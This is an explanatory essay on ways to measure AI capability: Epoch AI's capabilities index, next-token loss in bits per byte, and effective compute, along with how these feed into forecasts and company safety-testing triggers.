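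An index score can be a poor guide to how well a specialised model does on a particular kind of task. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a very small coding model, scores 84.5 on the index, about 21 points below Llama 2-13B at 105.4. Yet the two do about equally well on GSM8K, a test of school maths, at 35% and 34%.

On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the index explains 71% of the variation between models on average. In a separate analysis, Greg Burnham found that two numbers per model explain most of the variation across benchmarks. The first is close to the index. The second, which Burnham calls "Claudiness", is high for models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and maths.

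### Who chooses the benchmarks

According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and it added a set of older ones to widen the range of difficulty. Unsaturated benchmarks are those that current models still do poorly on, so the selection depends partly on what current models can do. Many of the older benchmarks test common sense and general knowledge, while the newer ones lean towards maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. A ten-point gain near 100 may therefore reflect rather different skills from a ten-point gain near 150.

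Newer benchmarks also tend to have steeper slopes, about 1.5 times as steep on average for those released since 2024, which could make steady progress look faster. The formula is supposed to correct for this by estimating each slope, but the correction relies on every benchmark's curve having the same shape.

The way results are grouped also affects the index. Epoch AI fits one overall score per benchmark, not the answers to individual questions. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would therefore make it count roughly twice as much, even though no model's answers had changed.

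*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also checked whether companies inflate their scores by optimising for particular benchmarks. It compared recent benchmarks that leading AI companies report in their announcements with recent ones they don't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units (about 3 index points) higher on the first group, which was not clearly more than random splits of the benchmarks would produce. This is mildly reassuring, though 19 benchmarks are not many for detecting an effect of that size.

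### Whether the data or the curve sets the intervals

The most serious objection is that benchmark scores don't determine how far apart the models are. Suppose three models have capabilities of 130, 140 and 150. If we relabel the middle one 135 and redraw every benchmark's curve so that a model at 135 gets the scores a model at 140 used to get, the gaps between the models change from 10 and 10 to 5 and 15. Every predicted score stays the same, so no benchmark result can show which labels are right.

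The same trick works for any relabelling that keeps the models in order. Only the assumption that all benchmarks have logistic curves, differing only in position and slope, rules it out, because the redrawn curves would not be logistic. The distances between models therefore come from the link function, while the scores determine their order. Mokken scaling, which drops the assumption of a fixed shape, gives an order but no distances.

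There is little reason to think that benchmarks of contest maths, computer use and story writing all have the same curve. A benchmark with many easy questions and a few very hard ones would have a different curve, with a flat stretch in the middle.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fit the scores about as well as the logistic curve, explaining 86.8% of the variation against 86.4%. The choice between them affects how large a gain appears. Going from 85% to 95% is the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 60% on the straight line, but about three times as large on the logistic curve.

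IQ has the same problem. Whether going from 85 to 100 is as large a gain in intelligence as going from 130 to 145 depends on how the test's designers spaced the scale. The closest parallel to the index is vertical scaling, in which educational testers link tests for different school years to measure how much children improve. Children's progress can appear to speed up or slow down as they get older, depending on the method. Those testers may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, while Epoch AI has a few dozen benchmarks and roughly 200 models.

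Giving every benchmark the same slope would help, because a point would then change the odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark, as an Elo point does against every opponent. But the scale would still measure success at benchmark questions, and a system with twice the odds of answering a maths question correctly isn't necessarily twice as good at maths.

### What survives other choices

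Epoch AI's FAQ compares the index to an IQ test and says that a score means nothing by itself. It says that equal gains in points are equally impressive "in theory", but that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index. When the index launched, for example, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

We can loosely check whether larger steps on the scale impress people more, and the evidence isn't encouraging. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* included older data, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0, yet many people were more impressed by the first. The paper suggests that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the second step feel smaller, and warns that its estimates for early models are unreliable. Either could be true, but in both cases people's impressions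 are weak evidence that the points are evenly spaced.

The overall trend is more robust. In the paper's 100 runs that each left out some benchmarks at random, the growth rate of the leading models was usually between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set. Fixing the scale with a different benchmark made little difference to the models' relative positions. These checks show that the result doesn't depend on any single benchmark. They can't detect a bias that most of the benchmarks share, because every random selection would have it too.

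A different curve would probably change small gaps, such as the one between o3 and o3-pro, much more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Across models, the index correlates at about 0.97 with rank order, so a chart of ranks looks much like a chart of index scores. This correlation supports the order of the models but is little evidence for the intervals between them, because ranks are a very poor unit. A company could make progress in ranks look much faster by releasing one large upgrade as a hundred small ones.

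### Anthropic's and METR's indexes

Anthropic used an internal version of the index, AECI, in its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, says that Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's implementation and fitted it to internal and external benchmarks. As in the original, a model doesn't need a score on every benchmark. Internal benchmarks can be harder than public ones and are easier to keep out of training data, so they may still separate models that have saturated the public tests. But outsiders can't recompute a score that depends on benchmarks they haven't seen.

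Claims about the speed of AI research now use index points. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic has gained points about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before. A different link function could change that ratio without changing whether Anthropic's newest model ranks as its best.

Kinniment and colleagues describe the statistical model for METR's own index, the MCI, in an appendix to the November 2026 update, separately from their checks on the time horizon.

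The time horizon is close to an index, since it also comes from a logistic curve. But METR measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes people, while Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from how well models do on it. Epoch AI therefore doesn't have to time people on month-long tasks, but its points have no meaning outside the set of models and benchmarks that produced them. Ten points on one index can't be compared with ten on another unless someone has scored the same models on both and worked out the conversion.

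## Prediction loss and compression rate

Cross-entropy loss measures how well a language model predicts the next token, which it learns to do in the first stage of training, called pretraining. The loss is the model's average surprise at the token that actually comes next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Unlike index points, which depend on the choice of benchmarks, it requires no benchmark. It also gives the size to which the model could compress the text.

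### Surprise in bits

If a model gave the actual next token a probability of 1/2, its surprise is 1 bit. A probability of 1/4 means 2 bits and 1/1,024 means 10. In general:

loss = average of log₂(1 / probability given to the actual next token)

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8, their surprisals are 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits. These add up to 7 bits, so the loss is 1.75 bits per token.

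A method called arithmetic coding can store this text in about seven binary digits. It starts with the range of numbers from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part assigned to the actual first token, divides that part in the same way for the second token, and so on. After four tokens, the remaining part has a width of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/128, and about seven binary digits are enough to specify a number inside it. Anyone with the same model can use that number to repeat the divisions and recover the text.

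A better predictor gives the actual tokens higher probabilities, so the final range is wider and takes fewer digits to specify. With exact arithmetic, the file is at most a bit or two longer than the total surprise, however long the text. As Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, training a model to lower its loss is therefore the same as training it to compress.

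### From tokens to bytes

Developers usually give the loss in nats per token. A nat is the same quantity calculated with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. The trouble with this figure is that models cut text into tokens differently. Longer tokens mean fewer predictions, but each is harder. Dividing by the length of the text removes the problem:

bits per byte = nats per token / (0.693 × bytes per token)

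A byte is one character in plain English text. The conversion can reverse a ranking:

| Model | Nats per token | Bytes per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 4.5 | 0.64 |
| B | 1.8 | 4.0 | 0.65 |

Model B's loss per token is 10% lower than model A's. But on a text of a million bytes, B makes 250,000 predictions and A only about 222,000. A would compress the text to about 80,150 bytes and B to about 81,150, so A is slightly better.

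The choice of tokens can still affect how well a model predicts. Delétang and colleagues trained models with 38 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on Wikipedia. The model that read single characters compressed Wikipedia text to 6.4% of its original size, while the one with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens compressed it only to 9.0%. This is a real difference between the two systems, and bits per byte reflects it.

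### The nearest thing to a physical unit

Bits per byte resembles the foot-pound more than any other candidate. It doesn't depend on how well or how fast people do anything. It has a true zero, which a model would reach by predicting every token correctly with certainty, and half as many bits means a compressed file half the size. Bits can also be added, so the bits for a book's first half plus the bits for its second half, given the first, equal the bits for the whole book. Two laboratories that test the same model on the same text, with the same amount of preceding text available to the model, should get practically the same number.

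Loss also falls smoothly as models grow. The best-known formula, or scaling law, comes from DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla:

loss = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the other five values to the results of many training runs. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as the model is trained on more data. E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the part of the text that no predictor could foresee.

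Suppose E is 1.7 nats per token, the other two terms add up to 0.8, and both exponents are 0.3. Making the model and its data each ten times as large divides each of those terms by 10^0.3, or about 2. The loss falls from 2.5 to 2.1, and two more steps bring it to 1.9 and then 1.8. Each step multiplies the computation by about a hundred, which is why people often convert differences in loss into computation.

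*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula fitted the original Chinchilla data well, but that its predictions for larger models got worse as the gap in computation between those models and the ones used for fitting grew.

The irreducible loss, E, also complicates the true zero, because no model can reach zero loss. Measuring how far a model's loss is above E instead would require knowing E very precisely. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports a loss of 0.334 nats per byte, or 0.48 bits, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base on recent text, and estimates E at 0.317 nats. By that estimate, the model could lower its loss by only another 0.016 nats. If E were 0.300, it could lower its loss by about twice as much.

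### Shannon's guessing game

Researchers tried to measure the unpredictability of English long before language models existed. Claude Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* describes an experiment in which a person guessed a passage one letter at a time and was shown the correct letter after each mistake. The person guessed 69% of the 129 letters and spaces correctly.

If someone guesses a passage letter by letter and each correct guess is replaced with a dash, the resulting text still contains all the information in the original. Shannon argued that the guesser's identical twin, who would make the same guesses, could restore the passage from the dashes and the remaining letters. A language model decompresses a file in the same way, with a second copy of the model as the twin.

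In a further experiment the person kept guessing until the letter was right. With 100 characters of preceding text, the first guess was correct 80 times out of 100. Shannon used the number of guesses to estimate the information in each letter, which he could compare with simple statistics:

| What the predictor knows | Bits per letter |
|---|---|
| Only the 26-letter alphabet | 4.70 |
| How common each letter is | 4.14 |
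| Also the preceding letter | 3.56 |
| Also the two preceding letters | about 3.3 |
| 100 preceding characters (spaces included) | about 1 |

The entropy of English is uncertain. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives Shannon's bounds as 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists later estimates ranging from 1.25 to 1.77 bits. The lowest of these came from an experiment in which people bet on the next letter.

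Language models can now play the same game with much longer passages. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) tested four models and found results within Shannon's bounds when they had seen 100 characters. But on ordinary web text, the bits per character kept falling as the preceding text grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Poems took more bits per character and did seem to level off. So there may be no single minimum for English, and DeepSeek's 0.48 bits doesn't contradict Shannon's lower bound, which applied to a reader who had seen only 100 characters.

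### Compression and benchmark scores

None of this shows that a better compressor is more capable. Delétang and colleagues provide some evidence that compression involves more than knowing English. They had the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, which DeepMind had trained mainly on text, compress a gigabyte each of text, images and speech. These are the compressed sizes as a share of the original:

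| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | 23.0% (LZMA2) | 58.5% (PNG) | 30.3% (FLAC) |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |
| Small model trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 216% | 228% |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. Chinchilla compressed the files better than programs designed for images and sound, apparently by learning their patterns as it processed them. The small model more than doubled the size of the same files.

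These figures leave out the size of the model, which the recipient needs to decompress the data. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so a gigabyte of data compressed and sent with the model comes to more than 140 gigabytes. Leaving the model out is reasonable when measuring prediction, but the test text then has to be new, because the model could have memorised old text.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared compression with benchmark scores directly. They tested 31 public models on 12 benchmarks in three areas, and measured how well each model compressed recent text from the same area:

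- web pages for general knowledge and common sense
- code from GitHub for programming
- mathematics papers for maths.

Each collection had about 100 million characters or more, and every model could see the same amount of preceding text, 1,900 tokens.

The average score rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell, even though the models came from many companies and differed in design and training data. The correlation was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area, and a model's average score was typically about 3 percentage points from the line. Huang and colleagues left the Qwen models out of the maths fit because those models showed signs of having been trained on the maths benchmarks.

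The link between compression and scores was much weaker when the text didn't match the skill being tested, for example between compression of web pages and maths scores. A straight-line relationship between bits and percentage points doesn't show that bits measure capability evenly, because percentage points don't measure it evenly.

### Equal drops in loss, unequal gains

In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that the relation is curved for code. They used a wider range of programming languages and tasks, including repairing and explaining code. They first gave each model a little extra training on the answer format, because some models were failing for trivial reasons. StarCoder2-3B, for instance, returned 136 empty answers on one benchmark before this training and one after it.

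Xuyang and colleagues found a straight line between bits per character and the logarithm of the score, with a correlation of −0.956. Each equal drop in bits multiplies the score by the same factor, so a drop that takes a weak model from 5% to 10% would take a stronger one from 30% to 60%. Plotted against the score itself, the relationship is a curve, and they suggest that the earlier straight line was a short stretch of it. The fit was poor for some tasks and for the database language SQL, perhaps because the models had trained mostly on Python.

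A simple calculation shows how such a curve could arise. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long, the model has the same chance of getting each token right, and one mistake spoils the answer:

| Chance per token | Loss per token (bits) | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.152 | 12% |
| 95% | 0.074 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.014 | 82% |

The second drop in loss is smaller than the first but raises the success rate by about twice as many percentage points. In this example, the logarithm of the success rate is an exactly linear function of the loss. Real benchmarks mix answers of different lengths and often accept several answers, so their success rates may not follow the same curve.

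Loss can also hide a large gain in one skill, because it is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model's probability for the correct answer rises from 1% to 90%. The loss on each of those tokens falls by 6.5 bits, but the average loss falls by only 0.0065 bits per token. Another model could get the same reduction by predicting commas slightly better.

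A model's training data therefore matters a great deal. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) describes two series of models with the same architecture but very different training data, and finds that models with the same loss can perform differently on tasks. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) also finds that training data has the largest effect on how a model's loss on one text relates to its loss on another. Two models trained on the same data to a similar loss should perform about equally well, even if their designs differ.

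Loss is most useful for comparing models that share a training recipe, but even then it can fail to predict task performance. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that loss fell steadily as chemical models and their training data grew, but didn't predict performance on some of the tasks the models were meant for. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found a close linear fit between loss and task performance in only 39% of cases. They also found that small changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

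### People are bad at predicting tokens

Although the unit needs no human reference, one can still ask where people would fall on the scale. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess the next token in passages of web text. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right, against 56% for GPT-3. (Shannon's subject did much better because letters are easier, many of them merely finishing a word that is already obvious.)

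Every player did worse than GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters. Practice hardly helped. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and got only 26% to 32% right.

Loss depends on the probabilities assigned to tokens, not just on which token is guessed as the likeliest. In a second experiment, 54 people judged how likely one token was compared with another, and their estimated loss was worse than that of the smallest version of GPT-2. This result is less reliable than the first because people could choose from only 11 probabilities, and they may have been bad at stating their confidence rather than at predicting. Unfamiliar tokens may also have disadvantaged people in both experiments, and the gap in the guessing game shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words.

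GPT-Neo-125M is still not more capable than the people who lost to it, since they can plan a week's work or follow a long argument and it can't. Writing a sensible sentence takes only one good continuation, while a low loss requires the right probabilities for all the continuations that other writers might choose, including rare names and habits of punctuation. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may win partly because they store more general knowledge, and that a model can predict well and still plan poorly.

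### Abilities that come after pretraining

Huang and colleagues tested only base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. Further training can make a model more useful but worse at predicting ordinary text, which raises its loss.

Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. *Echo Chamber* (2025) found that models trained this way on maths settled on one of the answer formats from their pretraining data, often becoming more accurate but less varied. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that solutions the base model used to write became less probable, whether they were right or wrong. On a test text made of those solutions, the trained model would have a higher loss than the base model, despite being better at solving problems.

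Pretraining loss helps predict how good a model will be after reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, a model's loss on human games predicted well how often it would solve a puzzle at the first attempt. The pattern was similar for a language model trained on maths, which did better after longer pretraining.

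Pretraining loss can't measure how much a model gains from later reinforcement learning. Two copies of one base model have the same pretraining loss, even if one then gets ten times as much reinforcement learning and solves many more puzzles. This could matter more as total training computation grows. For Shen and colleagues' 20-million-parameter model, the best share of computation for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total increased.

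*Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) tries to extend the unit to agents by measuring how many bits a tool saves. In one test, a small language model had to reproduce Wikipedia text in which every line ran backwards. It needed 2.877 bits per byte alone and 0.742 with a tool that reverses text. This saving of 2.1 bits per byte is more than four times DeepSeek's loss on ordinary text, even though any beginner could program the tool. The method also needs a fixed text or sequence to reproduce, whereas an agent asked to repair a program can usually do it in many ways. The number of bits the agent needs to encode one particular repair is weak evidence about whether its own repair would work.

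## Effective compute

Developers know how much computation, or "compute", they used to train a model, even when people disagree about how capable it is. They count it in floating-point operations, single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Training a language model typically takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training one with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations.

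Training compute has a true zero, adds up across training runs and doesn't depend on any benchmark. Loss also falls predictably as compute rises, which makes compute a tempting stand-in for capability. The compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold each year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Raw compute becomes a poor guide to capability once training methods improve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU. GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

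Effective compute is meant to account for differences in training methods. It is the amount of compute that an older reference method would need to match a model's performance. If a model trained with a new method using 10^24 operations performs as well as one trained with the reference method using 5 × 10^24, the new model's effective compute is 5 × 10^24 operations. The ratio of the two amounts, 5, is the new method's compute-equivalent gain.

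### Calculating the gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the procedure:

1. Train a model with the reference method, using compute C, and measure its performance.
2. Do the same with the new method, again using C.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the reference method would need to match the second result.
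4. Divide C′ by C.

Usually nobody has trained the larger old-style model that step 3 requires, so researchers fit a scaling curve to several models trained with the reference method and read C′ off the curve. They should also compare each method at its best balance of model size and data, because otherwise part of the gain reflects a badly planned training run.

The gain is the same at every scale only if the two curves have the same slope. Suppose that loss, measured above its irreducible minimum, falls as compute to the power 0.05 under the old method and 0.06 under the new one, and that the two are equal at some starting scale. To match the new method, the old one needs the new one's compute raised to the power 0.06/0.05, or 1.2:

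| Compute with the new method | Compute the old method needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 4 |
| 1 million | 16 million | 16 |
| 1 billion | 63 billion | 63 |

The new method does not change between the first row and the last, so a developer who only bought more chips would see its measured efficiency grow from 1 to 63.

The gain also depends on which method's budget we hold fixed. If the old method gets 1,000 units of compute, the new one needs 316 to match it, a gain of 3.2 instead of 4. At a million units, the gain is 10 instead of 16.

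### A constant gain or a growing one

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) give the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models on three standard text datasets and fitted a scaling law for loss in which parameters and data become more effective by a fixed factor each year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months (confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months).

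At that rate, the gain from 2014 to 2023 would be about 22,000-fold. Raw compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so effective compute would have grown about 22 billion-fold. Ho and colleagues were wary of this extrapolation because no comparison in their data showed a gain anywhere near 22,000-fold. They also tried models in which the slopes of the scaling curves changed over time, and these predicted the data about as well. They therefore could not clearly tell from their data whether the gain was constant or grew with scale.

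Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated this by training small models. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The part of the loss above the irreducible minimum scaled as compute to the power −0.093 for Transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. The Transformer's gain was 7.9 at a fairly high loss and 29 at a lower one. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its gain by about 2.4.

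Most other innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave small gains that didn't grow with scale. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made to the Transformer since 2017 gives a combined gain of 3.55 times, but the actual gain was 1.33 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates how much each part contributes. Multiplying published gains together is therefore a bad way to estimate the total.

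When they extrapolated their curves to the training budgets of 2023, they got a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data accounted for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 operations, the gain from all the methods they considered might be only about 20-fold. A statement like "methods are 3,000 times more efficient than in 2012" is therefore incomplete without the scale at which it applies.

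The 3,360 figure is very uncertain. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, so the extrapolation covers about five factors of ten. Changing the difference between the two slopes by up to a quarter in either direction gives a total anywhere from 485 to 35,860.

The choice of reference method can matter even more than the scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers trained with more compute each year. These are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their gain grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers, which amounts to no progress by the second measure.

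That second figure assumes that mixture-of-experts models are twice as efficient at every scale, which is probably wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that put the gain at factors of 7 and 20, and in both it rises with compute. Even so, the growth rate still depends on the reference. Gains can also shrink with scale. Forethought cites another study in which filtering the training data helped small training runs and hurt large ones.

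### Current estimates of the yearly gain

Researchers still disagree about how fast training methods are improving, partly because they measure it in different ways. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate it from the falling price of running open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts from how time horizons rise with training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measures performance with its capability index and uses two families of Llama models to estimate how much extra compute improves it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given score.

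The newest figure comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October. It pools four estimates, the main one being for the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it. (Tadepalli also uses "effective compute" in another sense, for the amount of research labour that running copies of an AI supply.)

| Source | Gain per year | Range given |
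|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, against LSTMs | 2.1 | |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 | |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4 to 5 | 1 to 10 |
| Epoch AI's best guess, February 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | 60 | |

Several of these figures are close to 3, but they don't all measure the same thing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI's guess is higher partly because it includes improvements made after pretraining.

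Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on whether we look at the best models or at those catching up with them using less compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that raw compute at the frontier grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period it studied, while methods shared across the industry became only 7.5 times as efficient. Yet the compute needed to reach more modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. Efficiency also differed between developers by a factor of up to 61, so there may be no single method for a given year.

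Catching up is easier partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But that 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability, but doesn't necessarily help anyone exceed it.

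Small samples can also give misleading estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month for a year, the total gain would be 5^12, or about 244 million. Epoch AI gives this as an example of an absurd result from fitting lines to very few models.

### Gains after pretraining

Davidson and colleagues wanted a common unit for comparing improvements such as better prompts, tools and extra training on selected data, which researchers report on different benchmarks. Most of the techniques they surveyed helped as much as increasing training compute at least fivefold, and some as much as increasing it more than twentyfold. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

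These gains depend heavily on the task:

| Technique | Larger gain | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tools such as a calculator and a search engine (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | over 7 on question answering |
| Training on cleaned scientific text | over 67 on maths | about 5 on science and engineering |
| The same, plus choosing the most common of many answers | over 2,000 on maths | over 6 on science and engineering |
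| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 on following instructions | none on many language benchmarks |

InstructGPT's effective compute is therefore either thousands of times its raw compute or no greater than it, depending on the test. More pretraining tends to improve performance on nearly everything, while many of these techniques help only with particular tasks. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute. Many of the figures are also lower bounds, because they come from published comparisons in which a small improved model beat a larger ordinary one.

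Reasoning models are a more general improvement. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on GPQA Diamond. Across several benchmarks and models, the gain was around tenfold but varied very widely, and about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

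### Compute spent at run time

Part of that tenfold gain comes from the extra compute that reasoning models spend thinking about each question. Epoch AI compared versions of Claude with this extended thinking on and off, and attributed roughly equal shares of the gain to training and to thinking. If the total is 10, each contributes a factor of about 3. The thinking also made the model write 10 to 20 times as much text.

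Effective compute wasn't designed to account for the thinking a model does before it answers. A developer pays for training once, but thinking adds a cost each time the model runs. Thinking can also give a single model several values of effective compute. Suppose a model trained by the reference method with 10^25 operations scores 60% when it answers at once and 75% when it thinks for ten minutes, and that a model trained by the same method would need 10^26 operations to score 75% when answering at once. The first model's effective compute is then 10^25 or 10^26, and its developer can choose which to report.

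A fixed limit on run-time compute would make comparisons fairer, but somebody has to choose the limit, and models differ in how much they benefit from a higher one. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some models now keep improving with run-time compute far beyond the most they used per task in training. For such a model, a test with a low limit would give too low a figure, and there may be no obvious point to stop raising the limit. A less misleading report would give performance at several run-time limits and list training compute separately.

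### When the old method can't catch up

Some methods can't improve past a certain point, however much compute they get. Suppose the old method's loss starts at 3.0 and can never fall below 2.0, and its distance from 2.0 is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. Reaching a loss of 2.5 takes about a million times the starting compute. Reaching 2.1 takes 10^20 times as much, and 2.01 takes 10^40. If a new model reaches 1.9, no amount of compute would let the old method match it, so the new model's effective compute is infinite, or undefined.

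The unit becomes useless well before that point. Nobody will ever use 10^40 times today's compute, and a small error in the estimated floor would change the figure by many factors of ten. Epoch AI argues that, for reasoning models, a very large gain may refer to a training run that is "purely fictional", because there isn't enough text in the world to carry it out.

Run-time compute has similar limits. On METR's tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon levels off at around ten minutes however much text it is allowed to produce, while GPT-5's goes beyond two hours. On a two-hour task, GPT-4o may not be able to substitute for GPT-5 at any realistic budget.

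One remedy is to adopt a newer reference method, but that changes the size of the unit. If doubling compute with the new method improves results as much as a thousandfold increase did with the old one, three doublings would raise effective compute eightfold measured against the new method and a billionfold measured against the old one.

### Safety policies and forecasts

AI companies have used effective compute to decide when a model needs new safety tests. According to the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment once six months had passed, or effective compute had more than quadrupled, since the last one. The version in force since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is organised around risk reports, so the fourfold trigger may no longer apply.

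A trigger like this is practical because a company can estimate a model's effective compute before training is finished. But how often it goes off depends on the assumed rate of progress. If raw compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute quadruples in about six months. That falls to a little over four months if methods improve tenfold, and about three if they improve sixtyfold. A company also has to decide whether to count gains from later training and longer reasoning. If it leaves them out, a model could become much more capable without setting off the trigger, which is a good reason to have a time limit as well.

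Limits on raw compute are easier to check, but they get weaker as methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would have to keep lowering any such limit, and cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 10^24 in two years at the lower rate, and about 3 × 10^21 at the higher one. Forethought thinks a fixed limit would weaken more slowly than these figures suggest, because many of the largest past gains appeared only as training runs grew, so stopping that growth would also hold back some of the gains.

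Forecasters use effective compute to measure better methods and more chips on a single scale. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, effective compute increased about 10,000-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The two models came out 29 months apart, so this is roughly what we'd get if raw compute grew fivefold a year and methods improved tenfold a year. If methods improved only threefold a year, the increase would be about 700-fold. GPT-5 used less raw compute than GPT-4.5, so it may not have followed the fivefold trend. The 10,000-fold figure is better read as an estimate that depends on the forecasting model's assumptions than as a measurement of the two systems.

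Even an exact effective compute figure wouldn't show how much more capable GPT-5 is. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses that a millionfold increase would make AI workers four times as fast and a thousand times as numerous, and would improve their rank within a profession by eight factors of ten. (Going from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 100th best is one factor of ten.) These guesses show how many assumptions are needed to translate effective compute into work.

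Tadepalli used simulations to forecast whether AI research done by AI could keep accelerating without more chips or more human researchers. It did in 49% of the simulations overall, but the result depended heavily on how fast efficiency improved. Research kept accelerating in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

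## Money: the value and cost of tasks done

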